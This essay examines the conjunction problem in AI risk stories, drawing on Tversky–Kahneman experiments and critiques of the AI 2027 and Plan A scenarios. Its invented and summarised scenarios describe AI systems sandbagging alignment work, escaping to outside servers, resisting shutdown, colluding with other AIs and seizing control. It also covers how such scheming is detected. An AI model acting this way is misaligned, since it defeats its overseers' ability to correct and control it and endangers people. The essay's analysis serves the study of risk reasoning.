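# Multiple scenarios and the conjunction problem in AI risk stories

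## Why added detail makes a story less likely and easier to believe

Anyone who explains a risk by telling a story about it faces the conjunction problem. Detail makes the story vivid, but each detail lowers the probability that events will follow that exact course. Writers on artificial intelligence often face this problem because many of them explain the dangers of advanced AI through scenarios, which describe events that could happen, with or without a claim about how likely they are. A forecast, by contrast, is a claim about what will happen or how probable it is, though readers do not always distinguish the two.

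Here is an invented example of such a scenario.

> In March 2031 a company in Toronto builds an AI system that can do AI research without human help, and has it design a successor. The successor comes out of training with a goal its makers never intended, and their safety tests miss it. A Korean rival is about to launch a competing system, so the company skips the remaining tests and releases its own. Electricity companies put the system in charge of their grids. It copies itself to servers in Iceland, beyond its makers' reach. Engineers try to shut it down and fail. The system then cuts the power, first in Portugal and later across the world, and millions of people die.

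The story illustrates the general claim that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. A person can take that claim very seriously and still think this particular story will almost certainly never happen.

### What the arithmetic limits

Under the conjunction rule, two things happening together can never be more probable than either one alone, or P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Every future in which the successor has an unintended goal and the tests miss it is also a future in which the successor has an unintended goal. There may be other futures in which it has such a goal and the tests catch it. Tversky and Kahneman (1983) note in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* that the rule holds whether or not the two events influence each other.

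The probability of a longer chain is the product of the probabilities of its steps, each given that all the earlier steps have happened. The Toronto story has ten steps, from the building of the research system to the fatal blackouts. If each is 80% likely given the ones before, the probability that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11%. The story also contains five details that play no part in causing the outcome: the date, Toronto, the rival's nationality, Iceland and Portugal. At 90% each, they lower the probability to about 6%. But 90% is far too high for a guess at the city, and with realistic estimates the probability of the exact story would be far below 1%.

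The story's 6% probability is a lower bound on the probability of an AI catastrophe, because every future in which the story comes true includes one. The total could be 7% or 70%, depending on how likely a catastrophe is by other routes, such as one with no rival, no power grid and no escape to outside servers. Removing Portugal from the story would make the story more probable without changing the probability of an AI catastrophe.

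### The experiments

People sometimes judge a combination of events more probable than one of the events in it, a mistake called the conjunction fallacy. The best-known demonstration concerns a fictional woman called Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination and social justice. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller or that Linda is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people judge probability by resemblance, and Linda resembles a feminist bank teller more than she resembles a bank teller.

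The same paper also contains experiments on outcomes with causes, which are much closer to a risk story, a chain of causes, than a character sketch is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate the probability of various events in 1983, on a nine-point scale that ran from less than 0.01% to 50% or more. Each person saw either an outcome alone or the same kind of outcome together with a cause. The participants were 245 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia and 115 people attending an international congress on forecasting in Istanbul. Most of the congress participants were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. The table gives the average estimates as geometric means, which keep a few very high answers from dominating.

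| Who judged | Outcome alone | Outcome with a cause |
|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood somewhere in North America drowns more than 1,000 people: 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people: 3.1% |
| Forecasters | The USA and the Soviet Union completely suspend diplomatic relations: 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the two powers completely suspend relations: 0.47% |
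| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically, and US oil consumption falls by 30%: 0.36% |

Adding the invasion of Poland to the scenario more than tripled its estimated probability, even though an added event can only make a scenario less likely. The oil result is weaker, and Tversky and Kahneman suspect this is because a large drop in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, so mentioning the price rise adds little.

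A crime problem in the same paper produced a similar result. Students read about a secretive importer under police investigation and ranked several possible findings by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% ranked it above his being a drug addict. This rose to 50% when the finding was that he had killed an employee to stop him talking to the police. In Tversky and Kahneman's experience, a motive has this effect when it explains the act, seems fairly likely in itself and does not occur to people unprompted. Much of scenario writing is finding causes like that. The Korean rival in the Toronto story is one, since it explains why a company would skip its own safety tests.

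The link between the events seems to matter more than their number. When students were asked about a man picked at random from a health survey, 58% wrongly thought he was more likely to have had a heart attack and be over 55 than to have had a heart attack. When Tversky and Kahneman changed the question so that the age described a second, unrelated man, the error rate fell to 29%. They propose that people find it natural to estimate how likely an effect is given its cause, and that this higher number then raises their estimate for cause and effect together.

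They wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination, show that an outcome is feasible and help to set bounds on its probability. But they warned that using scenarios as the main way to estimate probability can be "highly misleading", because an analyst can always make a scenario more convincing by adding plausible causes and typical consequences.

### What the critics dispute

Many psychologists doubted that the Linda results showed faulty reasoning, since participants may have been sensibly answering a different question. Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, had 18 students in Munich rank the statements about Linda and then explain the word "probability" to an imaginary person with limited German. Fifteen broke the conjunction rule, but only seven of the 39 paraphrases the students gave were mathematical. Hertwig and Gigerenzer argue that the students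 intelligently inferred a nonmathematical meaning, because an experimenter would have no reason to describe Linda if her description had no bearing on the answer. If "probable" means something like "plausible" or "credible", it is not a mistake to rank "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller".

The objection carries over to risk stories. Someone who calls the Toronto story "quite probable" may only mean that it hangs together.

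Tversky and Kahneman had tried to rule out this kind of objection by not using the word. They described a die with four green faces and two red ones, to be rolled 20 times, and offered $25 to anyone whose chosen sequence turned up. One option was RGRRR, and another was GRGRRR, which is the same sequence with an extra green in front, so it can never appear without the shorter one. Of the 125 students who played for real money, 65% bet on the longer sequence, which has a more natural-looking share of greens. Some people also made the error without reading the simpler option as excluding the other event. Practising physicians judged an unlikely symptom combined with a likely one more probable than the unlikely symptom alone in 91% of cases on average, and 60 of the 62 asked said they had understood that the patient might have other symptoms as well.

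The other dispute is about why asking for counts reduces errors. Tversky and Kahneman themselves found that the error rate on a version of the heart-attack problem fell from 65% to 25% when they asked "how many of 100" men instead of "what percentage", and to 11% when people also estimated the number of men over 55 first. They thought counts make it easy to see that one group is part of another. Hertwig and Gigerenzer thought instead that "how many" has fewer meanings than "how probable".

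Later work by Kahneman and Tversky found that the effect returned when different people judged the single category and the combination, whether or not they were asked for counts. Hertwig replied that "bank tellers and active feminists" could mean everyone in either group, as "friends and colleagues" does. Hertwig and Kahneman then ran experiments together, with Barbara Mellers as arbiter. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects* (Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, 2001), they asked people how many of 100 women like Linda fitted a description, using Hertwig's clearer wording, "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". When participants also judged one unrelated occupation, they gave 40.2 for the combination and 24.6 for bank tellers. When they judged nothing else, the gap disappeared (21.8 against 21.4). When they also ranked and judged five unrelated categories,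 it returned (22.8 against 14.3). Kahneman and Hertwig still disagreed about what the results meant.

Twenty years later, Chandrashekar, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency estimation and semantic ambiguity do not eliminate conjunction bias*, repeated the test with 1,032 people and no unrelated categories. Participants estimated that 9.9 in 100 were bank tellers, but when asked about feminist bank tellers they estimated 18.8 with the ambiguous wording and 19.6 with the clear one. The ambiguity of "and" therefore does not explain the effect. The study found no effect for James, a bohemian dropout who might be an artist or a Republican. The fallacy is real but depends heavily on the material, which is a reason to give the forecasting experiments more weight than the Linda problem when judging risk stories.

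Some of the criticism doesn't apply to those experiments. The forecasters answered in percentages, and they had no personality sketch that they might have assumed was relevant. Each saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the version that mentioned only a suspension of relations to rule out an invasion, as the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky observes in *Conjunction Fallacy*.

A commenter on the blog Overcoming Bias pointed out that when the detailed version gets the higher estimate, you can't tell from the comparison alone which estimate is wrong. The forecasters who read about the invasion may have guessed too high, or those who saw only the outcome may have guessed too low because they didn't think of an invasion. The second possibility is close to the unpacking effect, the tendency to judge an event more probable when someone lists its possible forms one by one. Similarly,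 a reader who had never imagined a route to AI catastrophe may have good reason to raise their estimate of the general claim after reading about one, but they can't have good reason to think the story more probable than the claim.

### Two opposite errors

Readers can overestimate how likely a story is. In *Burdensome Details*, on the site Read the Sequences, Yudkowsky argues that people let the plausible parts of a story make up for the implausible parts, as if probabilities averaged out, when each added part should make the whole story seem less likely. He suggests counting in bits, where each bit halves the probability. A claim that is as likely to be false as true counts as one bit, a very doubtful one might count as four, and the two together count as five, or one chance in 32. He advises asking how anyone knows each part of the story, since good evidence for one part doesn't support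 the others merely by appearing in the same story. For example, if China rejects a nanotechnology treaty in the story and an arms race follows, he would ask why it has to be China.

This error can also affect how people spend money. *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2008) cites a study in which Johnson and colleagues asked MBA students bound for Bangkok what they would pay for terrorism insurance. On average, they offered $17.19 for cover on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the entire trip, even though each option covered more than the one before. Yudkowsky worries that people will treat global risks the same way, funding a defence against one cinematic threat before a duller measure that would help against many.

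He adds that reassuring stories have the same weakness. "There is no danger, because of A, B, C, D and E" is a conjunction too. If the world's safety depends on all five, and each is 90% likely given the ones before it, the reassurance has only a 59% chance of holding.

The opposite error is to dismiss the general claim because the story is improbable. A reader may correctly calculate that the Toronto story has at most a 6% chance of happening, but then wrongly treat 6% as the probability of an AI catastrophe by any route.

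Yudkowsky calls a closely related mistake the multiple-stage fallacy: listing the stages on the way to some outcome, giving each a probability, multiplying them, and presenting the small product as the probability of the outcome. His main example is from August 2015, when the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination by listing six stages and putting each at about 50%. By the following March, Trump had passed four of them. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, while prediction markets stood at 74%.

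Yudkowsky finds three faults in the usual version of this reasoning:

- People fail to update far enough on the earlier stages. If Trump has won four times, the forecaster's original picture of Trump was probably wrong, and the later stages deserve higher numbers. In the Toronto story, a world that has reached step four is a world with weak oversight. Keep 80% for the first four steps and raise the remaining six to 95%, and the product is 30% instead of 11%.
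- People treat stages as compulsory when there are ways around them. Trump collected enough delegates that the contested convention, Silver's sixth stage, never took place.
- People favour middling probabilities, so a longer list gives a smaller answer. Split each of the ten Toronto steps in two, keep 80% for every half, and 11% becomes about 1% although nothing in the story has changed.

According to *Multiple stage fallacy*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, this fallacy may sound more persuasive to readers who have learned about the conjunction fallacy.

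People disagree about whether the method is a fallacy. Yudkowsky's second example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them, will work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional on the earlier steps, and that he had left out alternative routes because he thought one was much more likely than the rest. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy*, he also defends the technique in general because it makes forecasters think through the steps and guards against over-optimistic planning. In the discussion of one of Kaufman's Facebook posts, a former forecaster for the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, recalled that the top forecasters there used the technique all the time. But the post *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the technique gives systematically low answers, using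 AI takeover as its example. Its author was 75% confident that the post's claims were largely correct.

Kaufman is right about the mathematics. Multiplying conditional probabilities is valid, and two bad examples would not show that forecasters should avoid it. But the product gives the probability of catastrophe in general only if every route to catastrophe passes through every stage on the list. The Toronto story plainly does not meet that condition, and most scenarios would not either, so some writers use disjunctive arguments, in which any one of several routes would be enough.

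### Why writers keep the detail

Many writers include detail even though leaving it out would avoid these problems. They have reasons beyond holding the reader's attention.

Adding detail exposes gaps in a story. It is easy to write that "AI gains control of critical infrastructure", but the writer of a detailed scenario has to say who hands over the electricity grid and what they hope to gain, and may find no good answer. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, recommends testing policy proposals this way, by placing them in a concrete course of events and checking whether they still work. In a reply to a reader, the group explained that needing a major power to act against its own incentives counts against a plan.

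Detail also gives critics something to dispute, and the group wants people to publish their proposals and the scenarios that test them. An engineer who knows how grid operators work can challenge a specific step in the Toronto story, but can't do much with the claim that "AI could be dangerous". Tversky and Kahneman illustrate the general point with inflation forecasts. A forecast of 6% to 9% may be more valuable than one of 3% to 12%, even though the wider range is more likely to be right. They write that a hypothesis must risk refutation to be valuable, but that it loses value when refutation is nearly certain.

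By that standard, the reason for skipping the safety tests is worth including because readers can usefully argue about it, but the detail about Portugal is not. Even when cut to its ten essential steps, the story in the example had only an 11% chance of happening. Readers could still overestimate that chance or treat it as a reason to doubt the general claim.

Writers have four main remedies for this. They can give the story more than one ending, so that readers see the same beginning lead to different outcomes. They can publish several contrasting scenarios together, so that none looks like the forecast. They can argue that many routes lead to the same catastrophe, so that the general claim does not depend on any one story. Or they can attach a label such as "one of many ways" or "not a prediction" and trust readers to remember it.

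## One story with two endings

A story can split partway through and lead to more than one outcome. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is an example. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the project, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging. The story follows a single line from mid-2025 to October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using a powerful AI system that may be plotting against its makers. Readers then pick an ending. In one, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other, people cure many diseases and begin to settle the solar system.

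### The plot

The story follows an invented company, OpenBrain, to avoid singling out a real one. Its competitors are three to nine months behind. OpenBrain concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research, and by early 2026 it makes algorithmic progress 50% faster with its system Agent-1 than it would without it. In February 2027 China steals a later model, Agent-2, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, starts using it. A month later OpenBrain has Agent-3, which writes code better than any human, and runs 200,000 copies of it. By September it has Agent-4, whose 300,000 copies make a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

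Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the ones its makers intended. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of checkable questions, couldn't distinguish honest answers from answers that only looked honest. Agent-4 now plans to make its successor loyal to itself. Researchers become suspicious when they add random noise to copies of the system and its work on some alignment tasks improves, as if it had been doing that work badly on purpose. Probes of its internals also detect a lot of thinking about deception and takeover. The evidence is circumstantial, and DeepCent is only two months behind. A whistleblower leaks the researchers' memo to the New York Times, and amid the outcry the government sets up a joint oversight committee with the company.

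The committee votes 6–4 in both versions. Two members changing sides would be enough to turn one ending into the other.

In the race ending, the six vote to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the cause. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4, and Agent-5 becomes a trusted adviser to most senior officials. The USA and China fill special economic zones with robot factories and build up their arsenals. In 2029 they make peace by handing control to a jointly designed AI, Consensus-1, but the AIs that designed it were misaligned on both sides, and Consensus-1 serves those AIs. In mid-2030 it releases biological weapons in major cities.

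In the slowdown ending, the six vote to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the memory that Agent-4's copies share, brings in several dozen outside researchers, catches isolated copies telling contradictory lies, and shuts the system down. Its replacement, Safer-1, has to reason in English so that people can follow its thoughts. Safer-1 is slower, multiplying the pace of research by 20 where Agent-4 multiplied it by 70. To protect OpenBrain's lead, the president makes rival American companies sell it most of their computing power. The next model, Safer-2, has the goals its makers wanted. By April 2028 OpenBrain has superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans in every field, and it strikes a bargain with China's misaligned AI. A small committee of executives and officials controls the American system, and the story leaves open whether the committee will ever give up that power.

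### Why there are two

The authors wrote the race ending first. They wrote it one period at a time, asking what would happen next, until they reached an ending they had not chosen in advance. Then they threw the draft away and started again. They also drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people act out the decisions of companies and governments. For the slowdown ending, they instead asked what would most likely leave humans in control if the story branched at the vote.

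In *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, an August 2026 episode of the AI risk podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Lifland, a co-author of the forecast, why it needed a second ending when the team thought the race ending was more likely. Lifland said the team wanted to show what success would look like and which decisions separated it from failure. They also worried that a single ending would make them look more confident of disaster than they were, and hoped that treating both outcomes as plausible would appeal to a wider range of readers.

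The other reason is what they learned by writing it. For a while they tried to write a good ending that would still work if two or three months were too short to solve alignment, the problem of giving an AI the goals its makers intend. They could not make one seem realistic. A longer pause required the USA and China to behave in ways the authors found hard to believe, so they settled for a short pause that happens to be enough. Lifland says all the authors would agree that the people in that ending could not have been very confident of success.

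This is a good argument for the exercise. If the authors had only written that the world should slow down, they might not have found out how much their hopeful version depended on luck. But it also means that the two endings differ in kind, because the race ending follows what the authors thought most likely at each point, while the slowdown ending follows the most likely path to a result they had chosen beforehand.

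### The arithmetic of a branch

Suppose the shared opening, meaning everything before the vote, has a 5% chance of happening roughly as written. (The figure is invented, and generous for a plot with so many steps.) If the endings split that chance 70 to 30, the race ending has a 3.5% chance and the slowdown ending 1.5%, which still add up to only 5%. Ten endings would also add up to at most 5%, because none of them can happen unless the opening does.

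A second ending can correct a reader's estimate of what follows from the opening. A reader who finds the opening believable and sees only the race ending may conclude that such a world is doomed. With both endings, the same reader can see that catastrophe is 70% likely from that point and depends partly on what people decide. This is useful only to someone who accepts the opening. A reader who gives the opening one chance in a thousand will reject both endings, and if they were going to dismiss the general claim along with the story, the second ending gives them no reason not to.

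Even the 70–30 split is too simple, because a committee could vote to slow down and still fail. If slowing down works half the time, the slowdown ending has a 0.75% chance, and so does a third ending that the story leaves out, in which people heed the warning but lose control anyway.

The story could also have branched before the vote. The committee faces its choice only because researchers catch Agent-4, and in a footnote Kokotajlo and colleagues call it "very plausible" that the researchers would not. In that case there would be no leaked memo and no vote. If the chance of catching Agent-4 is one half, and its scheming ends badly whenever it goes unnoticed, then even a committee certain to vote for slowing down would save only a quarter of the futures in which Agent-4 schemes. Half of them would reach a vote, and the rescue would work in half of those. Placing the fork at a human decision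 makes the outcome look more dependent on that decision than the footnote suggests.

### What both endings take for granted

Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went through the scenario month by month in MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*. Many of his objections concern the shared opening:

- He thinks it "very wrong" to give one company a lead of three months or more. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are close together, and ideas spread between them when researchers change jobs or talk at parties.
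- He doubts that China would spend its best intelligence assets on stealing a model by February 2027, because he expects it to be content with following closely behind.
- He considers September 2027 too early for Agent-4, partly because he thinks China may well have blockaded Taiwan, where most advanced chips come from, by that August.

Harms's objections apply however the committee votes. If he is right about the size of OpenBrain's lead, both endings start from a mistaken premise. Yet he writes that his disagreements do not change the big picture of a dangerous path that probably leads to catastrophe. He rejects many of the story's steps but does not find that reassuring, which is the right way to apply the conjunction rule.

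Another of Harms's objections concerns the fork itself. In the opening, Agent-4 stays in its data centre because the authors judge that the risk of someone noticing an escape would outweigh the benefits. Harms expects it to escape, arguing that an AI that had read the scenario would know a committee might shut it down and would prepare. If he is right, the two endings can't simply share an opening, because a more likely vote to slow down gives Agent-4 more reason to act before the vote. The authors concede in a footnote that they could be wrong about this.

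Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a different complaint in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He argues that the scenario gives the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about where it is today. He finds this inconsistent, since by 2029 the story's doctors can cure cancer and even ageing, and people with such tools should also be able to protect themselves against a biological weapon. He suggests that better air filtering might cut the spread of an airborne disease fourfold, immediate warnings to infected people threefold, and a modest boost to the immune system 1.5-fold. Together, these would cut transmission about 18-fold, enough to stop even measles from spreading. He thinks a powerful AI might decide not to risk an attack with a high chance of partly failing, though he doesn't claim that people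 would win such a war.

Buterin's argument bears most directly on the race ending. The slowdown ending could have answered it by showing defenders with strong AI of their own, but there too a couple of superintelligent systems decide the future, and people survive because the stronger one has good goals. Both endings have a dominant AI and differ in whether it is friendly, so neither addresses Buterin's question of whether any AI needs to be dominant.

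Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors and filters. This argument is weak in the race ending, where the second-strongest AI is China's and has secretly sided with the American one against humans. Buterin allows for this by naming three conditions his defences need: some local security forces must be independent of Consensus-1, it must be unable to hack everyone's defences at once, and it must not control public debate so completely that nobody wants to defend themselves. Whether those conditions hold in 2030 depends heavily on how widely capable AI has spread by 2027, and AI 2027 settles that in its opening by giving OpenBrain its lead.

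### Why the likeliest steps make an untypical story

Harms also calls the scenario "unrealistically smooth". Over any 30 months he would expect a few upheavals, such as a war, a major terrorist attack, steep tariffs on chips, a criminal scandal involving an important chief executive, or drastic new laws, but the opening has almost none. He compares imagining the most plausible next step to planning a building project, where people underestimate the time because they leave out everything that might go wrong.

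Shocks can speed AI up or slow it down, but Harms argues that the delays can be much larger than the speedups. A story without shocks therefore tends to be a fast one. This explains how 2027 could be the most likely year in a forecast (the mode) while the median, the date with half the probability on each side, falls later. On the prediction sites he consulted, the mode for the arrival of general AI was around the end of 2027 and the median was 2031.

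A detailed story can fall behind its authors' beliefs before they publish it. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander explains that Kokotajlo's median for the take-off of AI research had moved from 2027 to 2028 before publication. The authors kept the earlier date because it was still Kokotajlo's mode, "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland likewise told AXRP that moving events by a year would have meant a lot of rewriting. Alexander suggests reading the scenario as faster than about 80% of the possibilities.

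Lifland says they aimed to make the story as plausible as possible at the level of detail they had chosen. On large questions, such as timing and government involvement, they tried to pick what they thought most likely. On smaller questions, they chose specifics they knew were improbable. He recalls giving their account of the AI's goals a probability of perhaps 10% or 20%, and says any particular answer would have been unlikely.

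But he also sees a problem with always choosing the most likely event. If a dramatic shock has a 3% chance of happening each month, the most likely outcome every month is that it doesn't happen, so a writer who follows that rule will never include it. If the months are independent, however, the chance of going 36 months without the shock is 0.97 to the 36th power, or about 33%. The shock therefore has about a 67% chance of happening at least once.

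The smooth story is the right choice if the aim is to find the most probable single sequence. It has a 33% chance, while a sequence whose only shock comes in month 14 has about a 1% chance. But there are 36 sequences with exactly one shock, one for each month, and together they have a 37% chance, so one is the most likely number of shocks. With five independent kinds of shock, each with a 3% chance a month, the chance of three years with no shocks falls to 0.4%.

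A writer can get a more typical story by drawing events at random according to their probabilities, so that a 3% event turns up about 3% of the time. Lifland thinks the team probably should have sampled more strange events this way, but he says critics could then point to each one as wildly unlikely, and they would be right about that event. For example, adding a war in March 2027 would have made the story more like a real three-year period, but also less likely to come true.

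The second ending doesn't address this, because both endings follow the same smooth opening. If the story had instead split at a shock, for example with a blockade of Taiwan in one version but not the other, readers would have seen how much the timetable depends on the absence of such shocks.

### Is the good ending advice?

Readers may well take a story as advice when one choice in it leads to human extinction and the other to prosperity. Kokotajlo and colleagues think that slowing down is the better vote, but they disown many of the decisions in both endings and say so in notes beside the text. Buterin's plot summary calls the vote to slow down the "path of safety", but adds that it leaves everyone dependent on a single AI staying friendly. Harms thinks the slowdown ending contains "wildly optimistic miracles" and wants readers to understand it as an exercise in hope. An online commenter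 who accepted the scenario's premises suggested publicising it so that politicians would push events towards the slowdown ending, which is roughly the reading Kokotajlo and colleagues were trying to prevent.

In July 2026 the same group, AI Futures Project, published a scenario it does recommend, *AI 2040*, subtitled *Plan A*. The group calls it "a recommendation, not a prediction", but considers it plausible enough to aim for. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040. Larsen, another co-author of both scenarios, told a reporter for Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread the development of AI over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

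Scott Alexander, who helped write the story, explains in *Introducing Plan A* that it begins in a world much like that of the earlier scenario. The authors stipulate that the American government makes only good choices, but everyone else has to behave believably, and other countries obstruct the USA when it suits them. The two powers take joint control of the supply of AI chips, track down existing ones, and move them to data centres that each side can inspect. They then raise the permitted level of AI together. In the mid-2030s they stop at systems about as capable as the most brilliant humans and set them to work on alignment.

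| | Slowdown ending (2025) | Plan A (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who slows down | One American company, for a few months | The USA and China, for about a decade |
| Agreement with China | Talks fail in December 2027, and the two countries' AIs negotiate a treaty in July 2028 | Joint inspection of AI chips, years before superintelligence |
| Superintelligence | April 2028 | 2040 |
| How the authors chose events | The likeliest way for humans to keep control after the vote | The best American choices, with believable reactions from others |

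Plan A looks a lot like the ending that Lifland and the others had been unable to write. They wanted a slowdown long enough to solve alignment properly but could not make the politics realistic. In the new scenario, they get that slowdown by assuming the part of the politics that is hardest to believe.

That would be cheating in a forecast, but it is legitimate in a recommendation. A doctor's advice can be good even if the patient is unlikely to follow it, and likewise a low chance that the USA will adopt Plan A doesn't count against the plan. The plan should be judged by how likely it is to work if adopted, and the conjunction rule still applies to that probability. Suppose that China has to agree, inspectors have to find nearly all the chips, the agreement has to last, and researchers have to solve alignment in time. If each step has an 80% chance given the ones before it, the plan has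 a 41% chance of working. That should be compared with the chance of a good outcome under another policy. Alexander reports that Kokotajlo sees Plan A as a floor in this sense, a baseline for judging whether any politician's proposal leads anywhere better.

The paper does try to work out which steps in the plan might fail. It estimates that inspectors could trace 98.5% of existing chips, and that a country using the hidden 1.5% would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage. The plan aims to finish in about ten years rather than fifty partly for this reason, and partly because arms control agreements often collapse.

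The stipulation still hides some of the difficulty. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that by 2028 the political leaders in the story already think about AI as safety researchers do and see it as inseparable from the rivalry with China, whereas most politicians treat AI and China as separate issues. The commenter also asked why the American government never takes over the AI companies, given how unpopular they are. If leaders wise enough to want the deal would probably also nationalise the companies, then "the USA chooses well" does not lead to the events in the story, and the later steps need new estimates.

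### Endings by other people

Kokotajlo and colleagues encouraged readers to write their own branches, starting wherever they thought the story first went wrong. They promised prizes for the best alternatives and later offered $2,500 for each good one. This is more ambitious than adding a second ending, because a critic who rejects the opening can branch off in 2026, before the story relies on most of its assumptions, and the new branch may cover futures that neither original ending could.

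The group also invited bets, which show where people disagreed. In a post on reactions to the scenario, the AI Futures Project worried that most of the bets it was offered came down to whether an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would happen in 2027 or 2028, which is a dispute about the story's opening. One exception was a bet with Jan Kulveit, who gave odds of eight to one that the scenario would prove less accurate than one Kokotajlo had written in 2021.

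Some of the work on new branches has gone through the group itself. MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertised places with the group on its page *AI Futures Project*. The suggested projects include scenarios that change an important variable and branch off from the main story.

One such alternative is *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), published on AI Futures Project's own blog. OpenBrain no longer dominates in this story, and two competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, are only a month behind it going into 2027. The change reflects the start of 2026, when several real companies seemed to be competing for the lead. The story also departs from the slowdown ending at the point where OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down. A commenter on the forum version, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control* (2026), praised its treatment of an Agent-4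 that resists and an American government that acts competently. Harms had objected to the lone frontrunner and to an AI that waits quietly in its data centre. The frontrunner was part of the original's shared opening, so neither ending showed readers a world without one.

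## Sets of contrasting scenarios

A scenario set is a group of contrasting stories that follow one framework and are published together. The stories do not have to start the same way, so a set can include a world without a lone frontrunner. One story might have a single dominant AI company and another a dozen rivals, while in a third AI progress stalls.

The endings of a branching story can't together be more probable than the opening they share. A set of separate stories avoids this limit, but it doesn't make any of the stories more probable. If five stories that exclude one another each have a 1% chance, there is a 95% chance that none of them happens. What readers learn from the set depends heavily on how its authors chose the five.

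### From nuclear war to the price of oil

The method goes back to Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist who described alternative paths to a war with the Soviet Union. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, writes that Kahn convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many outcomes, some of them desirable. Kahn used "scenario" much as a playwright would, to mean the synopsis of a plot. He stressed that his scenarios were hypothetical, and he saw no need for probabilities because he was not forecasting.

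Pierre Wack, a planner at the oil company Shell, adapted the idea for business. Prediction plays a larger part in Wack's own account than in a 2013 history in Harvard Business Review, which says that Shell's kind of scenario planning "has never really been about predicting the future".

Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalls that Shell used to plan six years ahead with a system that assumed more of the same. Around 1970 he and his colleagues at Shell's French company tried Kahn's approach instead. The two obvious uncertainties were whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise an oil market that favoured national companies. Two possible answers to each question gave them four scenarios. In this method, which is the simplest way to build a set, the planner picks two uncertainties, takes two contrasting values of each, and writes a story for each combination.

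Wack was disappointed with the result because crossing two obvious uncertainties produced obvious and conflicting strategies that managers could do little with. A later set of four scenarios for the whole Shell group had the same weakness, even though each was consistent and together they covered a wide range.

The exercise did teach the planners to separate what was uncertain from what was already settled. Wack's example is heavy rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows of the rain can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later. The planners looked for similar certainties in the oil market by asking what each producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon start to shrink, so it would prefer higher prices to higher output. Saudi Arabia would earn more than it could usefully spend, so it had little reason to pump as much as the oil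 companies expected. No country had both huge reserves and a pressing need for the money, so some plans that relied on cheap and growing supplies were going to fail.

In September 1972 Wack's team presented six scenarios in two families. In the A family, a supply disruption came in 1975, and the three versions differed in whether markets, governments or nobody dealt with it. In the B family, there was somehow enough oil. The team thought the A family was more likely and wrote the B family largely to show managers what their existing plans assumed.

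One B scenario needed what the team called three miracles. Explorers had to find enough oil in every major region, the producing countries had to be happy to drain their reserves for their customers, and there could be no war, accident or surge in demand, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff gave each region a 30% chance of yielding enough. If there were three regions and their chances were independent, the first miracle alone would have a probability of 2.7%. Wack used the conjunction rule to challenge a comfortable story, and he says it worked on top management because it "destroyed the ground many of them had chosen to stand on".

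It worked less well further down the company. No more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres acted on the scenarios, and Wack concluded that he should try to change the picture of the world on which managers based their decisions, rather than just produce a good document. The main scenarios of 1973, written before that autumn's oil embargo, all contained the disruption. The team added two "phantom" scenarios, in which it came five or 15 years late, so that Shell could measure how much it would regret preparing too early.

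So the best-known success of scenario planning relied on a forecast. Wack's team varied when the disruption would come and how high prices would go, because it did not know either, but Wack writes of the disruption itself that "we knew it would happen". He is also describing his own work, twelve years after the event. His account is good evidence that a set of scenarios can unsettle managers who expect more of the same, but weaker evidence that a set helps people when those who wrote it have no strong view about what is coming.

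### Combining more than two uncertainties

Two uncertainties are too few for a subject like AI, where the outcome may depend on technical progress, competition, security and diplomacy. Morphological analysis handles more. The analyst lists the uncertainties, gives each a few possible values, writes out every combination, and removes the inconsistent ones.

The number of combinations doubles with every yes-or-no question, so five questions give 32 and nine give 512. Analysts can judge pairs of answers instead of whole combinations. Nine questions make 36 pairs, each with four possible pairs of answers, or 144 judgments. Each pair of answers they rule out removes a quarter of the combinations.

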